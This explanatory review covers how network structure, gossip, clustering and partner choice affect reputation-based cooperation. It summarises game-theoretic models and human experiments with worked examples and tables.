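More ties give Ada more people to cheat, but also more people who might hear about it. When she meets one partner at a time, deterring her requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least c/(b − c) times k/(1 + χ(k − 1)), as shown earlier. With b = 3, c = 1 and no clustering, going from four ties to ten raises the required δ from 0.67 to 0.83. With χ = 0.5, it rises only from 0.44 to 0.48 and never exceeds 0.5, however many ties she has, because the number of partners who hear grows almost in proportion to the number she could cheat. Neumann's finding that the size of players' neighbourhoods had no visible effect on generosity fits this pattern, since neighbourhoods on a ring are highly clustered whatever their size.

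Degree has a different effect when everyone sees every act. Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks*, placed 400 players on a ring and varied the number of ties per player from 2 to 400, where everyone plays with everyone. Players either always give, never give, or give only to recipients with a good reputation. They play with their contacts and copy their strategies, but the whole population sees every act. Degree therefore doesn't change what players know about each other, so any effect it has comes from whom they play with and copy.

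Sasaki and colleagues compared the four assessment rules, with a 1% chance of misjudging each act. In one version, a single observer judges and everyone adopts the verdict, even when it is wrong. In the other, all players judge for themselves. The table shows how much cooperation remained in their long simulations, which had 1,000 periods per generation.

| Assessment rule | One shared verdict | Everyone judges alone |
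|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | Very high at almost every degree | Very high at almost every degree |
| Stern judging | Very high at almost every degree | Moderate with 2 ties, almost none with more |
| Image scoring | Highest at about 64 ties, then falls to zero | Highest at fewer ties, then falls |
| Shunning | Moderate | Almost none |

Without players who look at reputations, cooperation stayed close to zero at every degree, so the ring alone did not protect people who always give.

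Image scoring is the rule most sensitive to degree. With few ties, players who look at reputations take over neighbourhoods of defectors. Unconditional givers then replace them, and defectors return to exploit the givers. Because this cycle happens at different times in different places, some part of the ring is always cooperating. When everybody plays with everybody, there are no separate neighbourhoods in which cooperation can recover.

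Under stern judging with private opinions, having few ties only delayed the collapse of cooperation. In shorter simulations, with 50 periods per generation, sparse networks could reach nearly full cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In longer ones, disagreement had time to build up, and cooperation vanished at every degree above 2. Simple standing did well throughout, with a mixture of players who discriminate and players who always give. Murase and Hilbe's proof of instability does not cover this kind of mixture, but here the mixture was tested against only one other strategy, never giving.

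Righi and Takács found that the effect of density also depends on how players learn. When players copied their most successful contact, cooperation did not rise steadily with the number of ties, because a dense network gives a successful cheater more victims and more imitators. When players copied any contact who did better than them, cooperation increased with the number of ties. A dense network also has more triangles, which connected players need.

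### Distance and bridges

The distance that matters for gossip is the length of the shortest path from the victim to the cheater's next partner that avoids the cheater, rather than the distance between any two people. If Ada cheats Ben and her next partner is Cleo, this distance is 1 when Ben and Cleo know each other. If they don't, Ben's story has to reach Cleo through somebody other than Ada, even though Ada knows them both.

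In the unclustered ten-player network from David-Barrett's set, Ada's partners can't warn one another directly, but any two of them share two contacts besides Ada who can pass a warning on. With Neumann's probabilities, Cleo would hear Ben's story with probability 1/2 if they were friends, and with probability 1 − (7/8)², or 0.23, if they were linked only through two shared contacts. Beyond two steps she never hears it. So if people pass on second-hand news, a network full of four-person loops can partly contain a cheater even though its clustering coefficient is zero. But the extra step takes time, and a delay of one meeting removes more than half of the deterrent effect of instant gossip.

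A bridge is a tie that joins two otherwise separate groups. Bridges shorten the average path more than any other tie, and news can get from one group to the other only through them. Cheating is also safest on bridges. In the most clustered ten-player network, Dan's tie to Fay is one of two bridges between the groups. If Dan cheats Ben, the shortest route between the groups runs through Dan, who has no reason to pass on the news, so it can reach Fay only through the other bridge. Ben tells Eve, Eve tells her contact in the second group, that person tells a neighbour, and the neighbour tells Fay. In Neumann's simulation, the story would stop two steps before Fay.

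Redirecting ties at random did not help generous players in Neumann's simulation, although it creates bridges and shortens paths. Neumann's explanation is that a player can get away with annoying some of her contacts when enough others haven't heard about it. More bridges would help only if gossip travelled far enough to reach the people a cheater meets across them.

Bridges do little harm when most information stays inside the group. Righi and Takács also tested a network of four-person groups where everyone had three ties inside the group and one outside. There, connected players had a somewhat smaller advantage than on the random network, and unconnected players could take over if enough of them were present at the start. Three of Ada's four contacts belong to her own group, so a player who picks one of them at random usually learns how she treats people inside it.

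### Do hubs help?

In a scale-free network, most people have few ties and a few people, called hubs, have very many. A hub who gossips honestly can quickly give a large population a common opinion, like the common source in the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues. But if everyone relies on one hub, they cannot check what that person tells them, and any mistake or lie becomes everyone's opinion.

A hub is harder to deter from cheating when she has many partners who each matter little to her. Suppose Ada has 40 contacts who don't know one another and meets one of them per period. If she cheats, only the victim retaliates, so she loses one fortieth of her business, and deterring her requires a δ of 0.95. If her contacts formed 20 pairs of friends, the required δ would still be 0.91. The problem disappears if the number of people she meets per period grows in proportion to her ties, because each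 contact is then worth as much to her as a contact is to anyone else.

Simulations offer little evidence on which effect is stronger. Sasaki and colleagues mention preliminary results in which indirect reciprocity on scale-free networks produced high cooperation under a wider range of conditions, but they give no figures. Players in their simulations copy their contacts, so a hub could raise cooperation simply because others imitate it. In Neumann's model, news travels along ties but strategies do not, which would make the effect of hubs on reputation easier to see. Neumann also tried scale-free networks but did not report the results.

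### Is one report enough?

The rule printed in David-Barrett's paper requires several accusers, which protects honest people but lets a cheater exploit more people. In a network without triangles, Ben has nobody to ask about Ada because they share no contacts.

Giardini and Vilone used simulations to compare the two kinds of mistake. When listeners sometimes took a good report for a bad one, they excluded cooperators, but contributors in groups of four could withstand this even when it happened to almost half of the good reports. Cooperation suffered more when listeners took bad reports for good ones, because each defector they failed to exclude could join several groups at once. It suffered most when both kinds of mistake occurred together.

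When it is easy to find another partner, a single bad report is reason enough to refuse someone, because a group that wrongly rejects an honest candidate can take another. A wrongful refusal does much more harm between people with fixed partners. Ben loses the b − c he would have earned with an honest partner, and the partner may retaliate or tell others. So people with few, permanent partners have more reason to wait for confirmation, and they are also the most likely to have mutual friends who can provide it.

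Looking more than once can replace additional witnesses. Lab Manager's *A Method of ‘Look Twice, Forgive Once’ Can Sustain Social Cooperation* describes a mathematical model from the University of Pennsylvania in which this method can sustain cooperation without elaborate institutions for managing reputations. Suppose observers misjudge one act in ten. If Ben judges Ada by one act, he wrongly condemns her 10% of the time when she is honest. If he looks at two acts and forgives one bad one, he condemns her only if he misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. But his chance of trusting a cheater who always refuses to help rises from 10% to 19%.

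Neumann tried a different filter, in which people believe a rumour more readily if they already share the speaker's opinion of the target. Generous strategies then survived until p reached about 0.4 instead of 0.2. This improvement could be due entirely to players hearing far more gossip at the start of each generation, rather than to their scepticism. Nobody has an opinion at that point, so everyone agrees, and rumours pass with probability 0.8 at both steps, compared with 0.5 and 0.25 in the standard version.

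In a simulation by Du, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes*, cooperation was more common when players relied more on their own experience and less on the opinions of mutual contacts. Simplicial complexes are networks in which three people can interact as a group as well as in pairs. Each of the 500 players rated every contact by a weighted average of their own experience and the mean opinion of the contacts they shared. When mutual contacts' opinions dominated and the group game was a prisoner's dilemma, fewer than half of all choices were cooperative. Du and colleagues attribute this to second-hand information being slower to reflect changes in somebody's behaviour. However, players used these ratings only to choose whom to imitate, never to refuse someone with a bad reputation, so the result concerns good role models more than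 warnings about cheaters.

### Triangles do not rescue paying it forward

Clustering helps downstream reciprocity because a mutual friend can identify the cheater. Upstream reciprocity, in which people help because somebody helped them, lacks this benefit. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied it in a ring of n people, each of whom gives only to the next. If Ada stops giving, the person after her receives nothing and stops too, and so on until nobody gives to Ada. This deters her only if δ^(n−1) > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed about 0.58 in a ring of three people and 0.89 in a ring of ten.

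*Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* (Masuda, 2011) extends the ring model to networks in general. It finds that triangles, which are common in real social networks, don't promote upstream reciprocity in large networks, even though short loops work best on a ring. In the model, everyone gives to all their contacts. Someone who receives less than usual can't tell who was responsible, so they reduce every gift equally. Ada's refusal therefore hurts her only to the extent that the shortage gets back to her.

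In a very large network where everyone has four ties and there are no loops, a third of the shortage eventually returns. Ada saves 1 on each tie and in the long run loses a third of 3, which is also 1, so even a perfectly patient Ada only breaks even. If everyone instead belongs to two triangles, half of the shortage returns, and she is deterred if δ is above about 0.86, though a δ of 1/3 would be enough if her partners could retaliate against her directly. With six ties each, a fifth of the shortage returns without loops and a quarter returns if everyone is in three triangles, neither of which is enough to deter her.

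Masuda's computer calculations on finite networks showed the same pattern. Clustered networks required only slightly less patience than random ones, and in realistic networks cooperation became harder to sustain as the population grew. Scale-free networks did worse than those in which everyone had a similar number of ties. The temptation to stop giving falls on people with few ties, because they pass on so little that hardly any shortage comes back to them.

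In Dubey and Chakraborty's mix of upstream players, downstream players and defectors, an upstream player's position in the network mattered most when people had few ties. Those surrounded by other upstream players received many gifts and stayed grateful, while those next to defectors received few. Whether downstream players helped or harmed them also depended on their position.

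## What changes when people can drop cheaters and choose new partners?

In most of the models so far, Ben can refuse to help Ada but stays tied to her. In real life, he can often stop dealing with her and find someone else. Takács and colleagues describe ending a tie as a form of punishment, and reputation as a guide to choosing the next partner.

### Leaving instead of refusing

In many network experiments, players must choose one action for all their partners at once. Suppose Ben has four partners in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and only Ada cheats him. He earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. If he stops giving, he punishes all four partners. He can punish Ada alone by ending his tie to her, which raises his earnings to 6, and a new honest partner would raise them to 8. Leaving her also protects his reputation. Image scoring would count a refusal against him, but a record of only gifts and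 refusals doesn't show whom he has left.

Leaving hurts Ada only if she can't replace him quickly. Suppose she has one partner at a time and refuses him once. She gets 3 instead of 2, then waits w periods until somebody who doesn't know what she did accepts her. Honesty pays at least as well if

1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^w ≥ b/(b − c).

The right-hand side is 1.5 here. If Ada finds a new partner at once (w = 0), the left-hand side is 1, and she will cheat no matter how patient she is. A wait of one period deters her if δ is at least 0.5, and a wait of two periods if it is at least 0.37. If nobody ever accepts her again, the threshold is 1/3, the same as with instant gossip. Reputation lengthens the wait, because people who have heard about her turn her down. A shortage of free partners would also lengthen it, even if nobody knew anything about her.

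### How choosing partners creates clusters

*A Computational Game-Theoretic Study of Reputation* (Yan, 2014) lists a 2008 simulation by Fu and colleagues among those that found reputation important when players choose their partners. In models of this kind, players can copy the behaviour of a contact who earns more, and can replace a contact who has a bad reputation with someone who has a better one.

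Whether cheating spreads can depend on how quickly people change partners compared with how quickly they copy cheaters. Suppose everyone has four ties and only Ada cheats. She earns 4 × 3 = 12 per round, each of her victims earns 5, and all other cooperators earn 8. If her victims copy her now, cheating spreads. If two of them first replace her with cooperators, and she finds no new victims, her earnings fall to 6. The two who left now earn 8, so they have no reason to copy her.

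The same process creates clusters. Ben needs a replacement whose reputation he knows, and the easiest way to find one is to ask a friend. If Cleo recommends her friend Fay, Ben's new tie to Fay closes a triangle.

Clusters would form even if nobody asked a friend. Suppose 20 people, half of them cooperators, form ties at random, with probability 0.3 for each pair. Each person has 5.7 contacts on average, and the clustering coefficient χ is about 0.3. Cooperators average 2.7 ties to other cooperators and 3 to cheaters. If they replace all their cheating contacts with randomly chosen cooperators, each has ties to an average of 5.7 of the nine other cooperators, and χ among them rises to about 0.63.

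Here cooperation came before clustering, but a researcher who saw only the final network would find cooperative people in tight clusters and might conclude that clustering had made them cooperate. David-Barrett's simulations rule out an effect of cooperation on clustering, because the ties and the players' types never change in them.

Choosing partners can also speed up the spread of cooperation. In simulations in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (2014), cooperation on a small-world network, which combines high clustering with short paths, became stable only in groups of four, and only after a hundred generations. When groups chose a small percentage of their members by reputation, defectors died out after ten generations, and cooperation survived in larger groups too.

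### Whom would a newcomer trust?

*Trust based attachment* (Kates-Harbeck and Nowak, 2023) models people who choose partners by how far gossip about them would travel. When Ada interacts with Ben, the audience of her action is the expected number of her other contacts who hear how she treated him. The news starts with Ben, and everyone who hears it passes it, with probability p, to each of their contacts who knows Ada.

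In the earlier five-person network, Ada knows everyone, and the only others who know each other are Ben and Cleo. With p = 0.4, if Ada does Ben a favour, Cleo hears of it with probability 0.4, so the audience is 0.4. If Ada does Dan a favour, the audience is 0. In a group of four who all know one another, the audience for a favour is 0.99 at the same p, because each of the two people not involved can hear the news directly or through the other.

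Suppose Ben introduces a newcomer, Gil, who wants another tie. A larger audience gives a partner more reason to treat Gil well, so his probability of choosing someone is proportional to the audience that person would face. If he formed a tie with Ada, his news about her would reach Ben with probability 0.4 and, through him, Cleo with probability 0.16, an audience of 0.56. Cleo's audience is also 0.56. Dan's and Eve's are 0, because neither knows anyone Gil knows. Gil therefore chooses Ada or Cleo, and either tie closes a triangle with Ben.

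This holds for any network in the model, because only a friend of a friend can have an audience above zero. Every tie a newcomer forms after the first closes at least one triangle. Clustering therefore stays high as the network grows, whereas it falls towards zero in Miller and Tan's model of newcomers. The networks also have short paths and a few hubs, as many real ones do, but they lack the distinct communities of real social networks.

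People could hardly calculate these audiences, but Kates-Harbeck and Nowak found that picking a random friend of a random friend produces very similar networks when p is about 0.2 or less. They take this as a reason why people befriend their friends' friends. A simpler explanation is that people meet their friends' friends more often than they meet strangers. The model provides no way to distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't include cooperation or cheating, and instead assumes that a larger audience makes a partner more trustworthy.

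### How fast must ties change?

Experiments on fixed networks have mostly failed to sustain cooperation. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, tested whether letting people change their ties helps. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design. Groups of about 20 people played online, starting with a random 20% of all possible ties. To cooperate, a player gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 100. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

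In one condition the ties never changed. In two others, the computer picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round, told one person in each chosen pair what the other had just done, and let that person form or end the tie. Cooperation fell over time when ties were fixed and when the computer picked 10% of pairs, but stayed stable when it picked 30%.

A rough calculation shows why the rate could matter so much. Suppose everyone except Ada cooperates, and people keep or form ties only with those who cooperated in the last round. If Ada defects once and then cooperates again, she saves 50 points per neighbour. At the 30% rate, each of the 19 others has a 15% chance of deciding about her after that round. For every tie she loses or fails to gain, she misses out on 50 points per round until that pair is chosen again. Her expected loss is about 259 points at the 30% rate and 136 at the 10% rate.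 Defecting once therefore leaves her better off if she has at least three neighbours at the 10% rate, but only if she has six or more at the 30% rate. Participants started with 3.8 neighbours on average.

Four-fifths of that loss comes from new ties that Ada doesn't gain, because she begins with ties to only a fifth of the group. This fits the suggestion by Jordan and colleagues that people in quickly changing networks cooperate to attract new partners, even when their present neighbours defect. The calculation doesn't fully explain why cooperation lasted, since the saving from defecting grew as participants gained ties. It also leaves out neighbours who respond to Ada's defection by defecting themselves.

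Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found large effects even when players could change partners much less often. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds and could see everyone's last five actions. Depending on the version of the experiment, each player could make up to one, three or five changes every one, three or six rounds. Players could end ties freely but could form new ones only if the other person agreed. When they could make changes every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end, while it declined in fixed networks. Allowing one change every three rounds was enough to increase cooperation significantly.

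Players in these games could choose whom to approach, whereas Rand and colleagues' participants could decide only about the pairs the computer offered them. Experience may also have helped, because the same 108 people played all 94 games, averaging about 21 games each. Wang and colleagues adjusted for experience statistically.

In the first 82 games, half of the conditions started with four separate cliques of six people, and the other half with a random network in which everyone also had five ties. The starting network made no qualitative difference, so clustering at the start mattered little once people could rearrange their ties.

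*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, with 1,529 participants in 90 networks, found the most cooperation when people could change partners at an intermediate rate. According to Yan, one person in that experiment could form a tie without the other's consent. Very fast change might then let cheaters replace lost partners almost at once, so leaving them wouldn't deter cheating, but this explanation is untested.

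### Do people need to know strangers' reputations?

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, pointed out that participants in the earlier experiments could always see some of what others had done, so this information, rather than the freedom to change partners, might have caused the cooperation. They ran 24 sessions with 243 people in groups of 17 to 25. Everyone started on a ring with four ties and played 25 rounds without knowing the number in advance. Each cooperating neighbour earned a cooperator 7 points and a defector 10. After each round, players could end any of their ties and propose up to five new ones.

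Depending on the session, players saw none, one, three or five of each person's past actions. Cooperation lasted only when they saw at least one. Longer records made cooperators' ties last longer and led cooperators to link with one another more. Players seemed to judge others by a weighted average of each person's most recent action and overall share of cooperative actions.

*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) came to the opposite conclusion from an experiment with 2,675 people. According to a reply, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2018), participants played 16 rounds in which they could pay 50 to give a partner 100. They started with about four ties each, in networks with a χ of either 0.17 or 0.42. Some networks were fixed and others could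 change. Depending on the condition, players choosing new partners saw global reputations, local reputations or none. Wherever players could change ties in every round, cooperation was close to 100% after two or three rounds, even if they knew nothing about the strangers they approached.

Cuesta and colleagues objected that the "no reputation" players still knew what each partner had done in the last round, both when choosing an action and when deciding whom to drop. In their own experiment, players without records knew how many neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, and cooperation declined rapidly.

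The two results are compatible. In the experiment by Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, players could leave a partner who had cheated them, a form of direct reciprocity, and this was enough to sustain cooperation without news from anyone else. In the experiment by Cuesta and colleagues, players without records couldn't tell whom to leave. That experiment therefore shows that people need to identify cheaters, but not that they need to hear about them from others.

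First-hand knowledge can be enough to sustain cooperation because a cheater loses partners faster than she can replace them. If all four of Ada's partners leave her in one round and she can add only one new tie per round, she needs four rounds to replace them. In a large population where new partners are always available, the same players might cheat and move on.

In web-based experiments, Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2016) found that reputation did little to increase cooperation when people couldn't choose their partners. When reputation determined whether others chose them, a substantial share of those who would otherwise have defected cooperated (*Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*). However, the effect of partner choice can depend on who is in the network. In *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, Melamed,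 Simpson and Harrell (2017) sorted participants in advance into prosocial and egoistic types. Being able to change ties raised cooperation in networks of prosocial people but had no clear effect among egoists.

### Showing reputations, showing the network

In a village, people usually know both how their neighbours behave and who is friends with whom. Gallo and Yan (2015), in *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, separated these two kinds of knowledge. According to Yan's thesis, the 364 participants played in groups of 13 and started with no ties. In each round they ended or proposed ties, answered proposals, and then chose to either cooperate or defect with all their contacts. Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors lost 3 each. A defector gained 5 from a cooperator, who lost 5. People without a tie earned nothing from each other. The game lasted 13 to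 16 rounds.

Everyone could see the last five actions of their own contacts. Some groups also saw the last five actions of everyone else, some saw a map of all the ties, and some saw both.

| | No map of ties | Map of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Records of own contacts only | Low cooperation | Low cooperation |
| Records of everyone | Earnings about twice as high | Earnings about twice as high, and cooperators form their own community |

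The map did not change total cooperation. Public records increased it substantially, but partly because of how Gallo and Yan measured it. They counted the share of the 78 possible pairs in which both people cooperated and had a tie to each other. This share rises when cooperators form more ties, even if nobody behaves better. According to the thesis, the share of people who cooperated was significantly higher than in the baseline when players saw both the records and the map, but not when they saw the records alone (P = 0.063). With only seven groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Public records may have worked largely by helping cooperators find one another.

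The map changed who cooperated with whom. When players could see both the map and everyone's records, members of the largest community cooperated more than members of the second-largest. They also ended more ties and rejected more proposals from outsiders. PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015) reports that an interaction inside the cooperative community was worth 23% more than one in the less cooperative community.

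These groups became denser and more clustered as they cooperated. They started with no ties, so all of the clustering came from the players' choices. Part of the increase in clustering follows from the increase in density alone. Yan measures clustering as the share of all possible triangles among 13 people that formed. If ties were random, this share would be the cube of the density, so doubling the density from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise it from about 6% to 51%.

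When everyone's records were public, a player's number of ties strongly predicted cooperation, but their clustering coefficient did not. When only records were public, players with higher clustering were slightly less likely to cooperate, other things equal. Defectors had few ties or formed bridges between communities. As shown earlier, cheating is safest on bridges, but some cheaters may be there because cooperators pushed them out of the clusters.

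### When is a cheater worth dropping?

Participants in Wang and colleagues' first games rarely dropped cheaters, though many models assume that people do. A cooperator lost only 1 from a defecting partner and gained 4 from a cooperating one, so adding a cooperator was a better use of a change than dropping a defector. When players could make a change every round, cooperators accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals. Only 10% of all changes were deletions.

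With three or five changes per round, nearly everyone had a tie to everyone else by round four. Such a network has the highest possible clustering, but cooperation still collapsed. When a few people defected in later rounds, cooperators defected too instead of cutting ties with the defectors.

Wang and colleagues then raised a cooperator's loss from a defecting partner to 5 and made two defectors paired together lose 1 each. Deletions rose to 22% of changes. In seven of the nine games with these payoffs, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. The table compares what a tie was worth to a cooperator in each experiment.

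| Experiment | Tie to a cooperator | Tie to a cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues | 50 | −50 |
| Wang and colleagues, first payoffs | 4 | −1 |
| Wang and colleagues, changed payoffs | 4 | −5 |
| Cuesta and colleagues, 2015 | 7 | 0 |
| Gallo and Yan | 3 | −5 |
| Melamed, Harrell and Simpson | 50 | −50 |

Money doesn't explain every decision to drop a partner. In Cuesta and colleagues' 2015 experiment, a cheating neighbour cost a cooperator nothing, yet the vast majority of participants cut ties with defectors. Some presumably wanted to punish cheaters or disliked being cheated.

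### The excluded and the unknown

Dropping cheaters widens the gap between people inside and outside the cooperative cluster. Suppose eight of the 13 players cooperate and all have ties to one another. With Gallo and Yan's payoffs, each earns 7 × 3 = 21 per round. An outsider with no ties earns 0, and one who deals with the four other outsiders, all defectors, loses 12. In PsyPost, Gallo says one could argue that the defectors brought their exclusion on themselves, but that excluding people for something neutral, such as an accent, might be undesirable. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, note that networks create and sustain inequality by directing more of the benefits of cooperation to some people than to others.

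Exclusion is also hard to reverse, because people can't repair a bad reputation by giving to people with good reputations if none of those people will deal with them. According to The Harvard Crimson (2011), selfish players in Rand and colleagues' experiment often became isolated, and excluded players were twice as eager to cooperate afterwards. Exclusion may therefore reform people if somebody takes them back.

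Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, found that when reputations were uncertain, participants forgave defectors more often but also played more opportunistically, and both cooperation and earnings fell. Short records also allow opportunism. If players see only the last action, Ada can cheat in one round, cooperate in the next, and look honest to the next person she meets.

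Participants in these experiments could not leave the group, so a cheater met the same people again. Outside the laboratory, Ada can move to a place where nobody knows her. In the earlier ring of 200 groups, she can stay ahead of the gossip by moving to the next group every three steps. Each group that drops her then sends her to one that hasn't heard about her cheating.

Moving away from cheaters does not help honest people the way choosing partners does. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let participants move around a grid and play with whoever was nearby, and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating being cheated.

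Groups can protect themselves from unknown cheaters by accepting only newcomers whom a member introduces, as Ben introduced Gil. Ada would then need a friend in the next group before she could cheat anyone there. But this rule would also shut out an honest stranger with no friends in the group.

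## What have experiments and field studies found?

Many people can't easily replace a neighbour or colleague, so they can respond to a cheater only by refusing to cooperate. Models of these fixed relationships assume that people act on warnings about cheaters, that they don't blame others for refusing to cooperate with cheaters, and that potential cheaters expect both responses. Experimenters have tested these assumptions, mostly with students or online workers who played for small sums.

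### Do people act on gossip?

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), 14 groups of nine students played a game in which donors could give money to a partner. Donors saw a record of how the partner had treated others and, in some rounds, another player's comment, written in German, such as "generous player" or "nasty miser" (MindBlog, *facts are no match for gossip*, 2007). Players wrote more favourable comments about cooperators than about defectors, and donors cooperated more after favourable comments than after unfavourable ones.

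The comments influenced donors even when donors could also see their partner's record. Praise could lead them to help a partner who had been mean, and criticism could lead them to refuse a generous one. Because these donors learned nothing new about the partner from the comments, Sommerfeld and colleagues conclude that gossip has a strong potential to manipulate people.

People may have a more sensible reason than suggestibility to listen to gossip. A comment shows how someone else judges the partner, and in the models with private opinions, Ben needs to know what others think of Ada to predict how they will judge his treatment of her. The experiment can't separate this motive from suggestibility.

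The opportunity to gossip may also raise cooperation without anyone refusing a cheater. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, participants could send notes about their group members to those members' future partners, such as "This person is great, donated the full amount". These notes let future partners adjust their behavior, but they may also make people worry about their reputation or teach them what the group considers acceptable. An experiment that only compares groups with and without gossip cannot separate these effects.

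People gossip about conduct outside the laboratory. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study that sampled gossip in a Dutch community over ten days. Most of the gossip could help a listener judge how trustworthy, warm, competent or dominant the target was. Studies of California cattle ranchers and college rowing teams found that much gossip concerned people who had let the group down.

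Real reputations also cover more than gifts and refusals. Giardini and colleagues also review a study in Dominica that compared people's cooperative acts with their reputations. It found that simple models of indirect reciprocity did not capture how reputations formed. In Dominica and Peru, being known as economically competent affected cooperation in more situations than being known as helpful. If Ada is the best boatbuilder in the village, people may keep working with her even though they know she cheated Ben.

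### Do people excuse a justified refusal?

If Cleo thinks badly of anyone who refuses to help, Ben's reputation suffers when he punishes Ada. Rules such as simple standing avoid this by taking into account whom he refused, but the experimental evidence on whether people do this is mixed. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews that evidence. Milinski and colleagues found that donors treated defectors the same whether or not they could see whom the defectors had refused. In a study by Ule and colleagues, donors could buy this information cheaply, but those who considered only what the recipient had done outnumbered those who also considered to whom by about two to one. But Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels found the most cooperation when donors had both kinds of information.

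Tateishi and Imada asked 604 people in Japan to rate imaginary donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Each donor had either given to or refused a recipient who had given in all of the last five rounds (a good recipient) or in none (a bad one). Participants approved of giving to anyone, rating donors who gave to a good recipient only about 4 points higher than donors who gave to a bad one. They disapproved of refusing a good recipient but were neutral about refusing a bad one, a difference of about 16 points.

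Giving instead of refusing improved a donor's rating by about 20 points more when the recipient was good than when the recipient was bad, which is the direction that Kim and Murase's two conditions require. But giving to a bad recipient still earned a better rating than refusing, so Ben would look better if he gave to Ada. The participants' rule lies between image scoring and simple standing. It can support ostracism only if the extra approval Ben would get for helping Ada is worth less to him than the gift costs.

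In the same experiment, Tateishi and Imada also tested whether people judge more carefully inside their own group. They formed two groups by asking participants whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. When a donor gave, the recipient's reputation affected the donor's rating by 6 points more if both belonged to the participant's group than if both belonged to the other group. When a donor refused, group membership made no clear difference, so people excused a justified refusal about equally in either group, at least when the groups had no history of rivalry.

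Participants' own donation choices contradicted their ratings. Their odds of saying they would donate to a donor were about three times as high if the donor had refused a good recipient as if the donor had refused a bad one. None of the leading eight rules prescribes this. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation, but suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who always gave. The choices were hypothetical, so the study is better evidence of how people judge others than of how they would treat them.

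### Does clustering help without reputation?

Clustering might support cooperation even without gossip. Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if those around them do, so a circle of friends could keep one another cooperating. Suri and Watts (2011) tested this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, with online workers in groups of 24. Each participant had five neighbours, and the networks ranged from four separate cliques of six (clustering coefficient 1) to a random network (0.09).

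In each of ten rounds, participants received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 24 points per round, compared with 10 if nobody contributed. Participants saw what their neighbours had contributed, but received no information from anyone else and could not treat one neighbour differently from another.

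Contributions declined similarly on all five networks, and the smallest P value for a difference between them in any round was 0.17. In separate runs, Suri and Watts halved the pay from one cent per point to half a cent and found similar contributions, so small differences in stakes probably didn't matter much.

In a follow-up experiment, computers played four of the 24 positions, contributing either everything or nothing in every round. Participants contributed more next to a computer that gave everything and less next to one that gave nothing, so they were conditional cooperators. But the effect was about as large on the random network as in the cliques. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, which lowered contributions as easily as it raised them.

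In another 20 runs, Suri and Watts placed generous computer players side by side, so that some participants had two as neighbours. These participants contributed more than people who had none but less than people who had one, perhaps because they were tempted to free-ride on so much generosity. Generosity did not spread beyond immediate neighbours, as people two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions without any computer players.

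### Was the game too hard for any network?

Spencer (2018), in *Clustered Networks Protect Cooperation Against Catastrophic Collapse*, argues that the experiment of Suri and Watts could hardly have found an effect of clustering. In Spencer's model, a player cooperates if at least four out of five of her neighbours cooperated in the previous round. About 45% of the real participants contributed half their points or less in the first round, which Spencer counts as defecting.

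Under this rule, a clique of six recovers from one initial defector. The other five members each see four cooperators among their five neighbours and keep cooperating, while the defector sees five and starts cooperating. If two members defect, the other four see only three cooperators and stop cooperating, and two rounds later nobody in the clique cooperates. When 45% of people start by defecting, only about one clique in six has fewer than two defectors. But a collapse can't spread from one clique to another, because no ties connect them.

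The table shows how often Spencer's simulations ended with no more than 30% of the players cooperating.

| Network | χ | Runs with people only | Collapse if 45% start by defecting | Collapse if 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 4 | 89.5% | 11% |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 3 | 91.5% | 11.5% |
| Cycle of near-cliques | 0.60 | 8 | 94% | 21% |
| Small world | 0.41 | 4 | 99.5% | 64.5% |
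| Random | 0.09 | 4 | 99.5% | 72% |

With many initial defectors, cooperation collapses almost everywhere, so the networks give similar results. With fewer, clustering makes a large difference. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues concluded from a well-known experiment that the network was irrelevant, but Spencer adds that they compared only two networks, both with a χ of 0.4 or less.

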